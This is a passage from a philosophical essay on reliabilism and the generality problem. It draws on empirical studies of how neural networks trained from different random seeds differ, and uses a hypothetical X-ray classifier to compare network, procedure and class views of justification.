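Averaging over seeds hides how much the networks differ in reliability. If every network from another procedure were right 81.5% of the time at the new hospital, that procedure would be as reliable there as the company's, which yields 70 good networks and 30 useless ones. The two views would agree about the other procedure, because each of its networks would be as reliable as the procedure itself.

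Learning theory has a way of keeping the two levels apart. In 1984, as *Probably Approximately Correct* (2014) recounts, the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced *PAC learning*, short for "probably approximately correct". The definition uses two small numbers. A network is approximately correct if its error is at most ε, and the algorithm must produce such a network with probability at least 1 − δ:

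P(error of the trained network ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

So ε is the error rate a network should not exceed, and δ is the highest allowed probability that training produces a network that exceeds it. That probability is over the random draw of training examples and any random choices the training algorithm makes. Valiant's full definition requires the algorithm to meet these limits, given enough examples, for any ε and δ above zero and for every distribution of examples on which some rule in a given class makes no errors.

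The X-ray procedure fits this format, though not the full definition, because the new hospital's images come from a different distribution than the training data. ε is 0.05 for both the new hospital's images and ordinary ones, but δ is 0.3 for the new hospital's images and zero for ordinary ones. Someone who holds the network view can regard a δ of 0.3 as a serious fault in how the company makes networks while holding that only ε matters to an answer from a sound network. Someone who holds the procedure view has to explain why ε and δ should be combined into one figure, and why averaging is the right way to do it. She might instead require that at least 90% of runs produce a network that is right at least 90% of the time. The company's procedure would meet that requirement on ordinary images but not on the new hospital's.

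### How many networks to retrain

To estimate δ, the company has to count training runs. Suppose it retrains its network ten times with new seeds, tests each network on images without the scanner mark, and finds no shortcut networks. If a share q of all runs yields shortcut networks, the probability that ten runs produce none is (1 − q)¹⁰. For q = 26%, this is about 5%. So the company can be 95% confident only that at most 26% of runs yield shortcut networks. This is Langford's exact bound for a test with no errors, applied to training runs instead of test images.

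To get the limit on the shortcut rate below 5%, the company needs 59 clean runs, since 0.95⁵⁸ is above 0.05 and 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.048. With only one clean run, the limit is 95%. Testing that one network on more images wouldn't lower it, because the company would still have only one run.

By testing its network on 1,000 unmarked X-rays from the new hospital, the company could learn the network's accuracy there to within 4.3 points, but it could still know almost nothing about the networks that other seeds would have produced. On the procedure view, a doctor with that test result would have excellent evidence that the network's answers are usually right, but little evidence about whether they are justified. These are compatible, because most reliabilists allow a belief to be justified without anyone having evidence that it is. But the procedure view does make justification harder to check than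 it seems, and nearly impossible to check for a model that its developer can afford to train only once.

### Claims that one model beats another

The distinction between a trained network and its training procedure also matters when researchers claim that their model outperforms another. To compare two learning algorithms, researchers can train each once, test both classifiers on the same images, and apply McNemar's test. The test computes (|a − b| − 1)² / (a + b), where a is the number of images that only the first classifier gets wrong and b is the number that only the second gets wrong. A large value indicates a real difference. But Dietterich notes that this doesn't measure how the result would vary with another training set or other random starting weights, and says that researchers should use the test only if they believe this variation is small. For algorithms that can be run ten times,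 Dietterich recommends a test that splits the data in half five times and trains on each half in turn.

Medical imaging researchers have recently tried to work out how much the seed matters to such claims. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, start from an earlier estimate that 86% of papers on image classification make claims of superiority with more than a 5% chance of being false. That estimate left out variation between seeds. In their model for scans in which a network outlines an organ or tumour, the uncertainty about the difference between two methods has the variance

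SE² + δ₁² + δ₂².

SE² comes from the limited number of test images and shrinks as that number grows. The other two terms are the variances between seeds for each method (these δs are unrelated to the δ of PAC learning), and they don't shrink with more test images. In the simulations, when the standard deviation between seeds was one percentage point, a claim of superiority was safe only if the difference was more than three points. Differences of about one point were likely to yield false claims whatever the size of the test set.

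These figures may be too pessimistic, as Sanchez and colleagues acknowledge for large test sets. They took the one-point figure from studies with between 16 and 188 test cases. Jordan proves that variation between runs on a finite test set overstates, on average, how much the networks' true accuracies vary, because equally good networks make mistakes on different images. For two-way classification with calibrated networks, this adds a variance of about the error rate divided by 2m, where m is the number of test images. On 100 images, the test scores of equally good networks with a true error of 5% would therefore have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. The studies used scores other than accuracy, so the formula doesn't apply exactly, but some of the one point is probably noise from the test images, which SE² already includes.

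The seed terms belong in a claim that one way of training is better than another. A hospital choosing between two finished networks can leave them out, because a different seed would not change a network that is already trained.

### Accuracy for specific persons

The European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems, which include some medical devices, to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, argue that, to meet this duty, providers should examine more than the one model they sell. Under the Act, providers must also document a system's accuracy for "specific persons or groups of persons" as well as overall and, where appropriate, tell the organisations that use the system about this performance. Frohnapfel and colleagues take this to cover individuals,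 but a provider might argue that figures for groups are enough.

They propose training many models, keeping those with nearly the best overall accuracy, and calculating a *conflict ratio* for each person. This is the share of the kept models that disagree with the majority, so it ranges from 0 when all agree to 0.5 when they split evenly. With the 100 X-ray networks, which are equally accurate on the company's test, the conflict ratio is 0.3 for the ill patient at the new hospital and 0 for the healthy patient. Users would receive a tool that calculates the ratio for each new case, and would involve a human whenever it was high. Frohnapfel and colleagues say that this goes beyond what the Act currently requires of users.

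The conflict ratio depends on what varies between training runs. In an experiment with artificial data, Frohnapfel and colleagues made half of the cases impossible to classify better than chance, so their true conflict ratio was 0.5. Ten thousand decision trees (a simpler kind of model than a neural network) disagreed far too little about these cases when they all learned from the same data. Only 200 trees came much closer to the true ratio when each learned from its own random resample of the data. A provider who changed only the random seed could underestimate the conflict in the same way.

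A low ratio also doesn't show that the answer is right. If all 100 networks had relied on the scanner mark, they would have agreed about every patient at the new hospital and been wrong about half of them. Frohnapfel and colleagues give a different reason for caution about a ratio of zero, which is that the models may have been too similar to reveal a conflict that exists.

They also say that if equally accurate models disagree strongly about a person, those models are arguably incapable of making a reliable prediction for that person. On the network view, this doesn't follow. Thirty of the 100 networks would misclassify the ill patient, but that doesn't change the deployed network's accuracy, which is 95% for patients at her hospital. The disagreement is still a good reason to call in a doctor, because the hospital doesn't know whether its network is one of the thirty.

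## How much do networks from the same training procedure differ?

The X-ray example assumes that 30 of the company's 100 runs yield shortcut networks. Researchers have measured how much real networks vary by repeating the same training procedure many times and changing only the seed. The resulting networks usually score almost the same on ordinary test data, but their scores on unusual inputs can differ by from a fraction of a percentage point to more than sixty points.

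### Underspecified training

A training procedure is *underspecified* if it can return many networks that do equally well on held-out data from the same population as the training data. These networks may still behave very differently on other data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, contrast this with a more familiar failure. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions they judge to be cancerous. A network trained on images of these lesions would be less accurate on similar images if it ignored the ink, so every run should learn to rely on it and then fail in the same way on unmarked skin. If runs fail in different ways, the data probably allowed several solutions and the random seed determined which one training found.

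D'Amour and colleagues looked for such differences by retraining networks for several tasks and giving them *stress tests*, which use inputs that differ from the training data in some way that matters in practice. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On ordinary test photographs, the copies' accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on pixelated ones.

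Some of this spread could be noise from the finite test sets, so D'Amour and colleagues compared it with the spread that chance alone would produce. Chance could explain the spread on ordinary photographs (p = 0.203), but probably not the spread on ObjectNet (p = 0.002), a set of photographs of objects in unusual settings and positions. Even on ObjectNet, the standard deviation was only about 0.2 points. The networks' individual answers varied far more than their scores. On average, two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers for 16% of the ordinary photographs and 51% of those in ObjectNet.

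Another of their experiments resembles the company's situation. They made ten networks that detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random starting weights in the last stage of training. The networks' AUCs varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set (p = 0.007). Two of the networks had nearly identical calibration (how well predicted probabilities match actual rates of disease) for the four familiar cameras, but clearly different calibration for the new one. In a similar experiment with skin photographs, accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall, but small samples could explain most of this.

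### One hundred BERTs

Seeds have made a much larger difference in language tasks. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, *fine-tuned* (further trained) the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every run began from the same BERT, and the seed affected only the starting weights of a small classifier on top of it and the order of the training examples. On held-out examples, all 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

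McCoy and colleagues then tested the networks on sentences that expose a shortcut. In the training data, a sentence that shares all its words with another usually follows from it. But "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", and a network that relies on shared words gets every such pair wrong. On pairs with subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%. Guessing would have scored 50%.

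The seed didn't matter for some unusual sentences. None of the 100 networks scored above 4% on pairs such as "The student was stopped by the doctor" and "The student stopped the doctor", so their answers to such pairs are unreliable on both the procedure view and the network view.

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, asked whether the same 100 networks fall into distinct groups. They took pairs of networks with weights w₁ and w₂ and measured the error of the mixtures αw₁ + (1 − α)w₂ on ordinary examples, for values of α between 0 and 1. For some pairs the error stayed low for every mixture, and for others it rose in the middle. Grouping the networks by the size of this rise gave two clusters. Networks in the smaller cluster tended to treat a sentence as an unordered set of words, while those in the larger one were sensitive to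 syntax. Networks trained to recognise paraphrases also formed two clusters, and those deep inside a cluster became more firmly settled in it as training continued.

This gives some support to the X-ray example's division into sound and shortcut networks, since the seed did seem to select between strategies. But the division is less sharp here. Networks near the edge of one cluster behave a little like those in the other. The syntax-sensitive networks also use shortcuts, such as assuming that a sentence implies every clause it contains, so they treat "If the artist slept, the actor ran" as implying "The artist slept". Clusters like these may also be rarer among image classifiers. Juneja and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that classifiers fine-tuned from the same starting network could be mixed without the error rising.

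### Fifty readings of one X-ray

Retraining a network can change its predictions for individual patients a lot while barely changing its overall score. Zech, Forde and Littman (2019), in *Individual predictions matter*, fine-tuned a chest X-ray network 50 times, changing only the order of the training images. Its AUC for pneumonia averaged 0.760, and nearly all the runs were within 0.023 of one another. But one patient's estimated risk of pneumonia ranked at the 48th percentile of all test images in one run and at the 95th in another. For the average image and disease, the gap between the lowest and highest rank was 43 percentile points. AUC can stay almost constant because some patients move up in the ranking as others move down.

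A patient's rank can change without changing the diagnosis. The average predicted probability of pneumonia was only about 1%, so a patient's estimate could increase severalfold and the diagnosis could still be "no pneumonia". *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (Miller and Blume, 2026) therefore measures decisions separately, using a patient's *flip rate*, the share of pairs of runs that lead to opposite decisions. The ill patient at the new hospital, whom 70 networks classify correctly and 30 don't, would have a flip rate of about 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42%.

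Miller and Blume retrained each of their models 100 times, on simulated data and on records of heart-attack patients. Neural networks and logistic regression often performed equally well overall, but the networks' estimates for individual patients varied much more. Decisions were most likely to flip for patients near the treatment threshold. Changing only the seed could shift a network's estimates about as much as drawing a new set of training patients. So a defender of the procedure view who fixes everything but the seed may find about as much variation in individual answers as one who varies the data.

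How much the networks disagree depends heavily on the task. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 networks on five kinds of medical image, with 50 runs for each combination of data and architecture. For one architecture trained on images of blood cells, all 50 runs agreed on 98.8% of the images. For another trained on breast ultrasounds, all 50 agreed on only half. Even when every run agreed, the classification was sometimes wrong. Larger networks agreed more with one another only when they were also more accurate.

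### Language models trained from scratch

Fine-tuned networks share most of their training, so comparing them might understate how much the seed matters. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) instead trained 45 language models from random weights. With five existing models, these make ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each run used the same collection of English documents in a different order.

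Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was similar across seeds, apart from two runs of the largest model in which the training error spiked. The models' answers to individual questions were less consistent. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 1 when two models always give the same answer and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. κ peaked at about 0.7 early in training and then settled at about 0.5.

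Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, studied why agreement rises and falls. They compared the probabilities that two models give to each possible next *token* (a word or piece of a word). If these are p(s) and q(s) for token s, the difference between the models is

KL(p, q) = Σ p(s) log(p(s)/q(s)),

where the sum runs over all tokens. It is zero if the models assign the same probabilities. Fehlauer and colleagues averaged this difference over pairs of runs and many passages, using five of the ten seeds at each size, and found four phases:

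- For about 16 training steps, all the models give every token nearly the same probability, so they hardly differ.
- Until about step 256 they learn how common each token is, and become even more alike.
- Until about step 2,000 they begin to use the preceding words, and quickly grow apart.
- After that they slowly become more alike again.

The models' predictions improve throughout training, including in the third phase, so networks can become more accurate on average while their predictions diverge. In the last phase, larger models converge faster, and the smallest end up about as different from each other as they were before training. The models come to agree about frequent tokens and grammatical words such as "the", but they differ more about rare tokens at the end of training than at the start.

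### Speech and reasoning in 2026

Networks from the same training procedure can perform almost identically on familiar inputs but very differently on unfamiliar ones. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes six fine-tunings of a speech recognition model with about two billion weights, all starting from identical weights and using 460 hours of English recordings. The percentage of words the models got wrong differed by at most 0.04 points on held-out recordings from the same source, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection. The run with the lowest error on the familiar recordings had the highest error on Common Voice.

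The seed also affected how well the models served different groups. On another test set, the error rate for Black speakers varied by 4.68 points between seeds, while the usual 95% interval for a single run, which reflects only the choice of test recordings, was 1.76 points wide. When a larger model with eight billion weights was trained with three seeds, the gap between familiar and unfamiliar recordings was smaller but still clear, with error rates varying between seeds by 0.06 points on familiar recordings and 2.66 points on unfamiliar ones. Training on 960 hours of more varied recordings reduced the seed's effect on differences between groups but did not eliminate it.

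Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned an even larger language model, with about 35 billion weights, to reason in Greek by training a small set of added weights. Three runs that differed only in the seed scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. Kirouane and Petrocheilos put the uncertainty from their choice of 1,000 test questions at ±3.4 points, and conclude that the variation from training was roughly twice as large. This estimate is rough because, with only three runs, the true standard deviation between seeds could be anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

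All three runs reasoned in Greek and at similar length, with typical lengths between 132 and 152 words. But the low-scoring run failed to give its answer in the requested form on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two. Part of its low score may therefore reflect how it presented its answers rather than what it concluded.

### Variation beyond the seed

The seed is only one arbitrary influence on a network. In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) trained networks to forecast how much share prices would fluctuate. They used four architectures and three *optimizers*, the rules that turn the measured error into changes in the weights. In one experiment, they gave two optimizers the same starting weights and the same order of data. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the resulting networks' predictions were 1.3 to 7.8 times further apart than those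 of repeated runs with either optimizer. The networks trained with different optimizers still had typical errors of nearly the same size.

The procedure view ignores this variation because it holds the learning algorithm fixed. But a developer may pick an optimizer out of habit, so a defender of this view who lets only the random seed vary has to justify fixing the optimizer as well as the data.

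Fixing the seed doesn't always determine the network either, because the order in which a computer adds numbers affects the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps four significant digits and has to add 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 1,000, each 0.4 is lost to rounding and the total is 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, the total rounds to 1,001. Training involves a huge number of such sums, and a graphics processor splits them among many parallel units that may finish in a different order each time. Two runs with the same seed can therefore have slightly different weights after one step. The next step starts from those weights, so the differences can grow. Developers can often force the processor to use a fixed order, though this usually slows training. Ginjala and colleagues didn't do this, and they list the order of addition as uncontrolled in their experiment.

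So "the network from seed 41" may refer to more than one network. None of the experiments described here shows whether rounding alone can turn a sound network into one that relies on a shortcut. If it can, a procedure that includes the exact seed still leaves the outcome partly to chance, and a description that guarantees the same network must also include the order in which the processor adds numbers.

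### Why runs agree on ordinary inputs

There is a mathematical reason to expect well-trained networks to give similar answers on familiar data. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, start from a simple identity. Let E₁ and E₂ be the average squared errors of two networks that predict a number, and let Ē be the error of a third predictor that outputs the average of their predictions. The average squared difference between the two networks' predictions is then

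D = 2(E₁ + E₂ − 2Ē).

For example, if the true value is 1 and the two networks predict 0.2 and 0.8, their squared errors are 0.64 and 0.04. Their average prediction is 0.5, which has a squared error of 0.25. So D = 2(0.64 + 0.04 − 2 × 0.25) = 0.36, which is the square of the difference between the two predictions, 0.6.

The identity implies that if two networks disagree a lot, averaging them must lower the error a lot. But the average of two networks of size n is a network of size 2n. If both networks have nearly the lowest error possible for their size, and doubling the size would hardly lower it, then averaging can't lower it much either, so the two must nearly agree. In symbols, D is at most about 4(Eₙ − E₂ₙ), where Eₙ is the lowest error that a network of size n can achieve.

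This result applies only if training finds nearly the best network of its size, which it may not do. The result is also an average over inputs from one source, so networks that agree on the company's images could still disagree on images from the new hospital.

Networks from the same training procedure often differ somewhat on familiar data too. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) combined the predictions of independently trained language models, each with 300 million weights. They estimated the lowest error on held-out text that a single model of any size could reach with the same training method and data, and combining three models gave a lower error than that. If the models had made identical predictions, combining them would have changed nothing. These models were trained on only 200 million tokens, so combining models trained on more data might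 help less.

Networks trained from different seeds also share many of their mistakes. Lockfisch and colleagues cite a result that two well-calibrated networks from different seeds should disagree about as often as each is wrong. McCoy and colleagues' networks were wrong on about 16% of ordinary examples, but any two disagreed on only 6.9%.

### Different answers and different features

Two runs that answer differently may rely on the same features but weigh them differently, so their disagreement doesn't show that one of them uses a shortcut. If both X-ray networks rely on a lung shadow but one requires slightly stronger evidence to answer "ill", they will disagree about borderline patients. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found something similar in logic questions with the possible answers "true", "false" and "unknown". Changing the seed reduced one model's accuracy on questions whose answer was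 "true" from 84.7% to 17.3%. They attribute this to a shift in the model's default from "true" to "unknown" rather than to a loss of reasoning ability.

Equal test scores also don't show that two networks use the same features. The company's sound and shortcut networks do equally well on its test images. To find out which feature a network uses, researchers need inputs on which the features point to different answers, such as the doctor-and-lawyer sentences, which separate word overlap from word order. Even then, an intermediate score could mean that the network mixes two strategies or that it applies one strategy inconsistently.

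Kim and colleagues mention a theory that combining runs helps because different runs learn different features. On this theory, when any one of several features is enough to classify most of the data, a network tends to learn only one, and chance determines which. Real runs would then be more like the sound and shortcut networks. But combining networks also cancels out random errors when they all use the same features, so the improvement alone doesn't confirm the theory.

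### Models that developers train once

Almost all of this evidence comes from small models or from fine-tuning. The largest model that van der Wal and colleagues list as repeatedly trained from scratch is Llama-2-7B, a language model with seven billion weights. It was trained ten times, and the intermediate versions from those runs aren't public. The speech model with eight billion weights and the Greek one with 35 billion were only fine-tuned, three times each. Developers rarely repeat the full training of their largest models, so nobody outside the companies can directly measure how much those models' answers depend on the seed.

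The evidence on whether larger models differ less from one another is mixed. Fehlauer and colleagues found that larger models converge faster, which suggests that the largest ones might agree on most ordinary text. But Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases, and the larger one varied far more. After removing the noise from the finite test set, Jordan estimated a standard deviation in true accuracy of 2.08 points for the larger model and 0.21 for the smaller. Both findings may hold, since fine-tuning on a small task differs from training on a huge collection of text, but it would be risky to assume that size alone removes the seed's influence.

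### Where the procedure view finds luck

McCoy and colleagues' held-out test shows how answers might divide. All 100 networks got 6,526 of its 9,815 ordinary examples right and 526 wrong, and they split on the remaining 2,763, or 28%. When every run gives the right answer, and would also do so for similar questions, the seed makes no difference, so the answer isn't lucky on the procedure view. When every run is wrong, the error isn't due to an unlucky seed. When the runs split, a correct answer is lucky on the procedure view. Judging by these experiments, the questions that split runs often involve patients near a treatment threshold, rare words, or unfamiliar cameras and recordings.

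When networks disagree about a familiar input, the case is often difficult, and a single network may be unreliable about such cases too. The two views then lead to similar conclusions. They lead to different conclusions when one run is reliable on some kind of input and many others aren't, which is harder to find in the experiments. The best BERT was right about only 66% of sentences with subject and object swapped, so if justification requires 90% reliability, its answers about them wouldn't be justified on either view. The closest match to the X-ray example is an earlier experiment that McCoy and colleagues describe, in which 50 networks learned to replace symbols in a sequence. All of them usually scored above 99% on ordinary tests, but on the most variable of the unusual tests their scores ranged from nearly 0% to over 90%. The researchers had deliberately left certain kinds of example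 out of the training data, much as the X-ray example's author left unmarked scans out of the company's data.

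## Do proposed solutions to the generality problem choose between them?

Epistemologists have proposed several general rules for identifying the type of process behind a belief, and one of these might decide between the network view and the procedure view. They wrote the rules for human believers, so applying them to the X-ray networks goes beyond their original use. None of the rules clearly supports the procedure view. Several point to a third position, the *class view*, on which all networks that reach their answers in the same way share one method, whichever run produced them. On this view, the deployed network has the same method as the other 69 sound networks and a different method from the 30 shortcut networks.

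### Algorithms and parameters

Lyons holds that two belief-forming events belong to the same type if and only if they use the same algorithm and have the same values for all the *parameters* that affect the algorithm. An algorithm here is a step-by-step way of getting from an input to an output, specified down to the steps that the hardware carries out directly. For example, one can find 12 × 34 by looking up the answer in a huge table, by adding 12 thirty-four times, or by multiplying digit by digit and adding the results. The answer is 408 each time, but these are three algorithms and therefore three processes.

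The algorithm alone isn't enough to identify a process, because someone may use the same algorithm when sober and when drunk. The process also depends on parameters, which are general psychological variables that affect processing across a wide range of inputs in a way that psychological laws describe. Attention and mood are parameters, but the day of the week and the truth of the resulting belief are not. A difference in subject matter isn't enough to make two processes different. Recognising dogs and recognising cats are probably the same process, because damage to the mechanism for one would also impair the other.

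Suppose someone "multiplies" two numbers by adding them. She gets 2 × 2 right, but Lyons says her belief is unjustified because her algorithm usually gives wrong answers. A shortcut network is in a similar position when it correctly classifies a healthy patient at the new hospital.

### What is the network's algorithm?

The company's programmers could describe their networks' algorithm as multiplying and adding numbers layer by layer. All 100 networks do this, and so does any other network with the same layout, including one with random weights and one trained to tell cats from dogs. If the weights aren't parameters, all these networks' answers belong to a single type, which is far broader than the procedure view requires.

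One can also describe the algorithm by what the network has learned to do, such as detecting a shadow in the lungs or detecting the scanner mark. On this description, sound and shortcut networks use different algorithms.

This second description fits the multiplication example better. A processor repeats the same cycle whatever program it runs. It fetches an instruction, carries it out, and fetches the next. If that cycle were the algorithm, looking up a product and adding repeatedly would be the same process on the same computer. They are different processes because they take different steps from the problem to the answer, and sound and shortcut networks are different processes for the same reason.

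Even if a program consists only of instructions, and weights are just numbers that the instructions use, the weights may still count as parameters. The visual system judges distance by combining several cues, such as the difference between the two eyes' images, and Lyons counts the weight it gives to each cue as a parameter. How much a network's answer depends on lung shadows, and how much on the scanner mark, seems to be the same kind of variable.

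An individual weight fits the definition less well. Its effect depends on millions of other weights, and no law describes what the four-thousandth weight does. Swapping two units in the same layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but none of the network's answers. It would be odd to say that the rearranged network uses a different process. So the parameters are more plausibly general facts about how the network weighs its evidence, which supports the class view. If every weight did count, the result would be close to the network view.

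Even sound networks may differ in such general facts. One may need a slightly darker shadow than another before it outputs "ill", and a detector's response threshold affects processing in general. Lyons mentions that a reliabilist could use ranges of values to keep types from becoming too narrow, which would let networks with similar thresholds share a method.

Counting training as part of the process wouldn't give the procedure view either. Lyons leaves open how far back a process goes, but holds that its type includes the algorithm and parameters of every psychological process that contributed to the belief. If training is one of these, the type is training by the company's procedure followed by classification in the deployed network's way. The type need not specify the seed, since no law describes the effect of using seed 41 instead of seed 42. But a run that produced a shortcut network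 still doesn't belong to this type, because it shares only the training stage. To include that run, a defender of the procedure view would have to leave out of the type how the network classifies images, as well as which seed it came from.

The main difficulty is choosing how to describe the process. Lyons acknowledges that he took his types from psychology rather than neuroscience because of his epistemological interests. When William Alston proposed a similar theory, Conee and Feldman objected that one belief-forming event falls under the laws of several sciences. It may be an electrochemical process, a visual process and a case of face recognition at once. Psychology is an established science with its own ways of telling human processes apart, but neural networks have no equally established psychology. The case for describing them by what they have learned therefore rests largely on the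 comparison with ordinary programs.

The theory also leaves open which environment matters. Some reliabilists judge a process by its reliability in the environment it was designed for. If the company designed its system for its own hospitals, a shortcut network would be 95% reliable by that standard, and its answers at the new hospital could count as justified.

### Dividing the runs by reliability

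In 2004 James Beebe proposed a rule that uses statistics to decide how narrow a type should be. Dutant and Olsson (2013) explain in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?* that all members of the type must first solve the same information-processing problem, use the same algorithm and share the same cognitive architecture, meaning the same basic capacities. Many types meet this condition. If seeing in a certain way meets it, so does seeing in that way on a Wednesday.

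Beebe therefore adds a test for which further details to include. A factor F is statistically relevant to a type T if

P(true belief | T and F) ≠ P(true belief | T).

A type is *homogeneous* if no factor divides it into parts with different reliability. The relevant type is the broadest homogeneous one that includes the belief. For a belief formed by sight, the type specifies the lighting, because good light usually makes vision more reliable, but not the day of the week, which makes no difference.

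We can apply this rule to the answers that all 100 networks would give at the new hospital. The networks have the same task and layout and, on the programmers' description, the same algorithm. Together they are right 81.5% of the time, but their answers don't form a homogeneous class, because each sound network is right 95% of the time and the shortcut networks are right 50% of the time. Among the sound networks, the exact seed makes no difference to accuracy. The answers from seed 41 therefore form a homogeneous class, but the broadest such class contains the answers of all seventy sound networks, as the class view requires.

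This argument works however we describe the algorithm, because Beebe's first condition separates sound and shortcut networks if they use different algorithms, and the statistical test separates them if they use the same one. But it does depend on the invented numbers. One real sound network might be right 94.9% of the time and another 95.1%, and since Beebe counts any difference in reliability, the division would then continue down to single networks.

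The rule can also select more than one type, as it does for the deployed network's answers about ordinary images. Suppose that the only possible factors are the kind of network and the kind of image:

| | Ordinary images | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Sound networks | 95% | 95% |
| Shortcut networks | 95% | 50% |

The top row (all answers by sound networks) and the left column (all answers about ordinary images) are both homogeneous. Neither contains the other, so a sound network's answer about an ordinary image belongs to two broadest homogeneous types. Dutant and Olsson use a table with the same pattern to show that Beebe's rule doesn't always pick out a unique type. Having two types doesn't matter here, because both are 95% reliable. A sound network's answer at the new hospital belongs to only one such type, the top row, because the right column isn't homogeneous.

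### A division that doesn't stop

Dutant and Olsson object, more damagingly, that truth itself is a statistically relevant factor. Of the sound networks' answers, 95% are true and 5% are false. Beebe's rule requires separating the true answers from the false ones, which gives one class with a reliability of 100% and another with 0%. Every true belief then comes from a perfectly reliable type, so a shortcut network that calls a healthy patient healthy would be as justified as possible.

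Dutant and Olsson prove that ignoring small differences in reliability still leads to the same collapse, for any tolerance below fifty percentage points. A tolerance of ten points would keep the networks with accuracies of 94.9% and 95.1% together, but it would still separate a type's true beliefs from its false ones. Once separated, the true beliefs have a reliability of 100% and the false ones 0%, and the reliability of a type that produces both is at least fifty points from one of these.

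Another repair is to exclude factors that refer to the truth of the belief. Wesley Salmon included a restriction like this in the statistical method that Beebe adapted, but Beebe left it out. Dutant and Olsson reply with a case in which Smith thinks that any tree with biggish leaves is a maple. He is much more likely to be right when there is maple DNA nearby. "Near maple DNA" doesn't refer to the truth of his belief, but it would be absurd if the DNA made his belief justified.

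The same problem arises for the X-ray networks. Suppose that everyone with the disease, and nobody else, has a certain antibody. At the new hospital, a shortcut network correctly answers "healthy" for every patient without the antibody, but it would have given that answer whatever their blood contained. Even with Salmon's restriction, its answers about these patients would come from a perfectly reliable type.

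In *A New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem*, Kampa revises Beebe's rule to exclude both truth and antibodies. A subclass counts only if its task, algorithm and architecture are together more specific than those of the larger class, as mauve is more specific than purple. Suppose a type has produced three true beliefs and two false ones, all with the same task, algorithm and architecture. Beebe's rule separates the true beliefs from the false ones, but Kampa's keeps all five together, so the type's reliability is 60%.

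With this repair, however, the argument for the class view depends on how we describe the algorithm. If a network's algorithm is what it has learned to do, the sound networks have a more specific algorithm than the whole group, and we may separate them. If the algorithm is only the multiplying and adding that all the networks share, we may not separate them, and the type would include every network with this task and layout, whether or not the company's procedure produced it. That type is broader than the procedure view's, but it would still count the shortcut networks' failures against the deployed network.

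One might instead separate the networks by their tasks. Kampa treats a task as a way of matching outputs to inputs, partly so that the conditions in which a belief forms can make a difference. Reading scans with a mark and reading scans without one could then be different tasks. But if the inputs can divide tasks this finely, it isn't clear why reading each patient's scan wouldn't be a separate task.

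Tolly (2019), in *Rejecting the New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem*, argues that Kampa's rule either makes types far too narrow or fails to clarify what reliabilism implies, depending on how we interpret it. In the X-ray case, if every difference in inputs makes a new task, each type again has only one member. If only some differences do, we can't apply the rule to the deployed network until someone specifies which ones.

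### What the diagnosis is based on

Under Juan Comesaña's 2006 rule, if someone believes p on the basis of evidence e, the relevant type is *believing p on the basis of e*. Matheson explains in *Is there a well-founded solution to the generality problem?* that, on Comesaña's view, any account of what beliefs are based on would also solve the generality problem.

Hardly any two X-rays are identical, so if a network's evidence were the whole image, the type "believing that the patient is ill on the basis of exactly this image" would usually have only one instance for each network. It is more natural to say that a network bases its answer on whatever in the image made the difference. The sound networks then base the answer "ill" on a lung shadow, and they all share the type "believing that the patient is ill on the basis of a lung shadow". A shortcut network at the new hospital believes that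 a patient is healthy on the basis that there is no scanner mark, and such beliefs are true half the time. Comesaña's rule therefore also supports the class view, provided that networks can have evidence at all.

It may be hard to find out what an answer is based on, as it was for the suspicious pattern that Pedersen and colleagues found in one manufacturer's scans. The evidence can also be described more or less specifically, as a shadow, a shadow low in the left lung, or a shadow of exactly this shape, and the features these descriptions pick out may differ in how reliably they indicate disease. Matheson argues that Comesaña's proposal leaves the generality problem unsolved and commits reliabilists to new, unacceptable verdicts.

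Lyons objects that Comesaña's rule ignores how the believer gets from the evidence to the belief. A badly trained network might answer "ill" whenever there is a shadow anywhere in the image, including shadows from jewellery. When it responds to a real lung shadow, its belief and its evidence match a sound network's, so the rule gives both answers the same standing. But the badly trained network, like someone who multiplies by adding, gets this case right by a process that goes wrong in many others.

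McEvoy (2005), in *Belief-independent processes and the generality problem for reliabilism*, also defines process types by their inputs and outputs. Two perceptual beliefs come from the same type of process if the scenes are perceptually equivalent and the beliefs are of the same kind. If "equivalent" means that the scenes look alike to people, a sound network and a shortcut network that both classify the same patient as healthy have used the same type of process. If it means that the scenes are alike to the believer, the two networks have used different types, since a shortcut network treats all unmarked scans alike.

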